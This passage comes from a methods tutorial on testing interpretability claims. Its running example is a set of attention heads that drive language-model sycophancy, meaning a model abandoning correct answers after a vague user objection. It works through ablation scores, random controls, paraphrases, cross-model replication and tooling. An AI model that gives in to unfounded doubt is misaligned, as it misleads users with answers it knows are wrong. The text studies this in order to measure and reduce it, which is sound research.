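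Neither formula accounts for answers that change without an objection. If the probability of a wrong second answer is 0.05 in neutral conversations, even an empty set of heads has a sufficiency of 0.05 / 0.60 = 0.08. Subtracting 0.05 from both averages lowers the sufficiency of the three heads to 0.25 / 0.55 = 0.45.

The comparison also depends on the scale. Removing the heads lowers the probability by 0.36, while the heads alone raise it only 0.25 above the baseline. In log-odds, removal has the smaller effect, a change of 1.6 compared with 2.1 for the heads alone. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas are not the only correct ones, so it is best to report the raw averages along with the scores.

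### Random heads and other behaviours

The researcher next ablates random sets of three heads from the same layers in the same way. On average this lowers the probability of giving in by 0.03, a twelfth of the effect of the chosen heads. The average alone doesn't show how often a random set does as well as the chosen one, so Huang computes

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random sets and k is the number whose effect is at least as large as that of the chosen heads. If none of 1,000 sets reaches 0.36, p is about 0.001. Huang saved computation by averaging effects already measured for single heads. That wouldn't be a fair comparison here, because the chosen heads were ablated together and may interact.

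Barez and colleagues recommend using random sets for the sufficiency test too. The example has no random-set figure for that test, so its 0.5 is weaker evidence than its 0.6.

Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on others. Suppose that ablating the three heads changes the probability of a right answer to an undisputed question by 0.04, and the probability of following a request to reply in French by 0.05. Then

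specificity = |effect on target| / (sum of |effects| on all behaviours) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.05) = 0.8

The sum includes the effect on the target, so the score depends on how many other behaviours the researcher tests. A set of heads that affects all three behaviours equally scores 0.33. With ten control behaviours and an average effect of 0.045 on each, the chosen heads would score only 0.44, although they would be no less specific. The researcher should also choose control tasks that the model can do, unlike the arithmetic in Huang's experiment.

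A harder control uses questions that the model first answered wrongly, so the user is right to object. If ablating the heads also stops the model from correcting these answers, the heads make it reconsider whether or not the objection is right, and removing them would be a poor remedy for sycophancy.

### Paraphrases and a second model

The heads might respond to the exact words "are you sure?", so the researcher repeats the ablation with other objections, such as "Hmm, really?" Barez and colleagues measure consistency for each question and then average over questions:

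consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect across phrasings) / (average squared effect)

This score can be high even when the effect is small for one phrasing. If the effects for four phrasings are 0.36, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.10, consistency is 0.87, although the heads hardly matter for the last phrasing, so the separate effects are more informative.

The hypothesis can also be tested on questions without answer letters. Chen and colleagues found that when users stated an opinion, eight of the ten most influential early heads in Llama were the same for multiple-choice and free-form questions. However, "I believe the answer is (B)" names an alternative and involves some different heads from "are you sure?", so it is not a paraphrase of that question.

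Head 11.4 in a second model is unrelated to head 11.4 in the first, so the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of heads. The claim that a few heads have a large and specific effect can still replicate, though the number of heads may well differ. When the prompt stated an opinion, patching four heads reduced sycophancy from 100 to 13.5 percent in Llama, while patching ten left it at 18.6 percent in Mistral and 23 percent in Gemma.

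The second model also has to give in often enough to provide cases to study. After "are you sure?", Llama gave in on 38.6 percent of the questions it could answer correctly, Mistral on 10.7 percent and Gemma on 0.8 percent. Gemma had only 12 usable questions, too few to analyse its heads.

It is easier to compare the model with its base version, from before it was trained to follow instructions, because the heads have the same numbers in both. In Llama, seven of the ten strongest early heads for stated opinions were the same in both versions. The ten strongest in the instruction-tuned version had less than half as much effect in the base version.

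### The verdict

If the paraphrases give similar effects, these numbers support at most this claim: "In this model, replacing the outputs of these three heads lowers the probability of abandoning a correct answer after a vague objection from 0.60 to 0.24, far more than replacing random heads from the same layers does, and it affects two other behaviours much less." This claim is roughly on the fourth rung of Huang's ladder.

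The numbers don't support "the model gives in because of these three heads". The probability is still 0.24 without them, they restore only half of the behaviour on their own, and a different set might score just as well. This is common. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour and are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

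"These heads detect the user's doubt" isn't supported either, because no step tested what the heads carry. A test by Chen and colleagues could check this. They inserted a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. Heads that fetch answers made the model much more likely to give the first question's answer, but heads that carry a stated opinion had about a fifth of that effect. This suggests that the opinion heads mostly carry a reference to something in their own prompt. If the three heads' outputs make the model give in on an unrelated question where nobody objected, the heads carry a general signal such as doubt. If not, the outputs probably depend on the particular question or answer.

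There is no established threshold for calling a necessity of 0.6 high or low. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may have no theoretical basis, so a researcher should choose them before looking at the second half of the data. They also warn that a full evaluation can require too much computation for large studies. In the example, testing 1,000 random sets on 200 questions takes 200,000 runs for a single phrasing. Using 100 sets would reduce this to 20,000 runs, but then p could not fall below about 0.01.

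### Changes for a vector or a set of neurons

The order of the tests stays the same for other parts, but some of the steps change.

| Step | Activation vector | Set of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Reset the projection to its value in the neutral conversation | Give the neurons their neutral activations |
| Sufficiency | Add the vector to neutral conversations, at a strength that occurs naturally | Give all other neurons their neutral activations |
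| Random control | Many random directions of the same length | Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer |
| Extra checks | Several strengths, both positive and negative, and fluency | Stability of the selection |

The fluency check is especially important with this measure, because a vector strong enough to make the model guess would raise the probability of "giving in" to 0.75. The researcher should therefore read some of the model's complete replies at each strength.

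For neurons, the researcher repeats the selection on random halves of the first half and counts how many neurons recur. If few do, a good result on the second half supports a claim about neurons chosen by this method, but not about these particular neurons. For the sufficiency test, the researcher must also decide whether to leave the attention heads running. If they keep running, information about the objection can reach the last position without the chosen neurons, and the score will be too high.

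### Software and model size

Memory is the main constraint on model size. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion takes 140. Chen and colleagues ran each analysis of their models, which have 7 to 9 billion weights, on one 48-gigabyte GPU in at most four hours. Huang's main experiment on GPT-2 small took under four minutes on an ordinary processor.

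TransformerLens is a common tool for choosing, patching and ablating heads. It records activations and lets a researcher replace them during a run. Earlier versions rebuilt every model in the library's own code. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced a new loader that keeps the original implementation and supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The loader could not split a model across several GPUs when it was released in April 2026. The library's repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, lists this as a later addition, but several models with 30 billion to more than 100 billion weights still needed verification on large hardware. The new loader leaves the weights unprocessed by default, whereas the old one rescaled and centred them. The TransformerLens migration guide explains how to restore the old processing, which matters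 when comparing heads' direct contributions to the logits with older results.

*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) makes it easier to repeat a test on a second model by offering a common interface to more than 50 model variants, built on the NNsight library. When it loads a model, it checks that interventions change the output. This check is useful because an update to a widely used model library once changed the format of layer outputs in Qwen and Llama, which silently broke many experiments. The interface did not yet give access to neuron activations inside the MLPs, so experiments on neurons need NNsight itself.

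Steering and the logit lens also work on larger models. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) ran both on Llama-3.1-70B by splitting the model across GPUs. An earlier logit lens tool had run out of memory on the same model.

Researchers without such hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which hosts open models and runs experiments on them remotely. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models up to Llama-3.1-405B. Most published work still uses much weaker models. A conference abstract from the same project, *NDIF*, reports a survey of 184 recent interpretability studies that found a 40 percent gap on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, between commonly analysed models and frontier systems.
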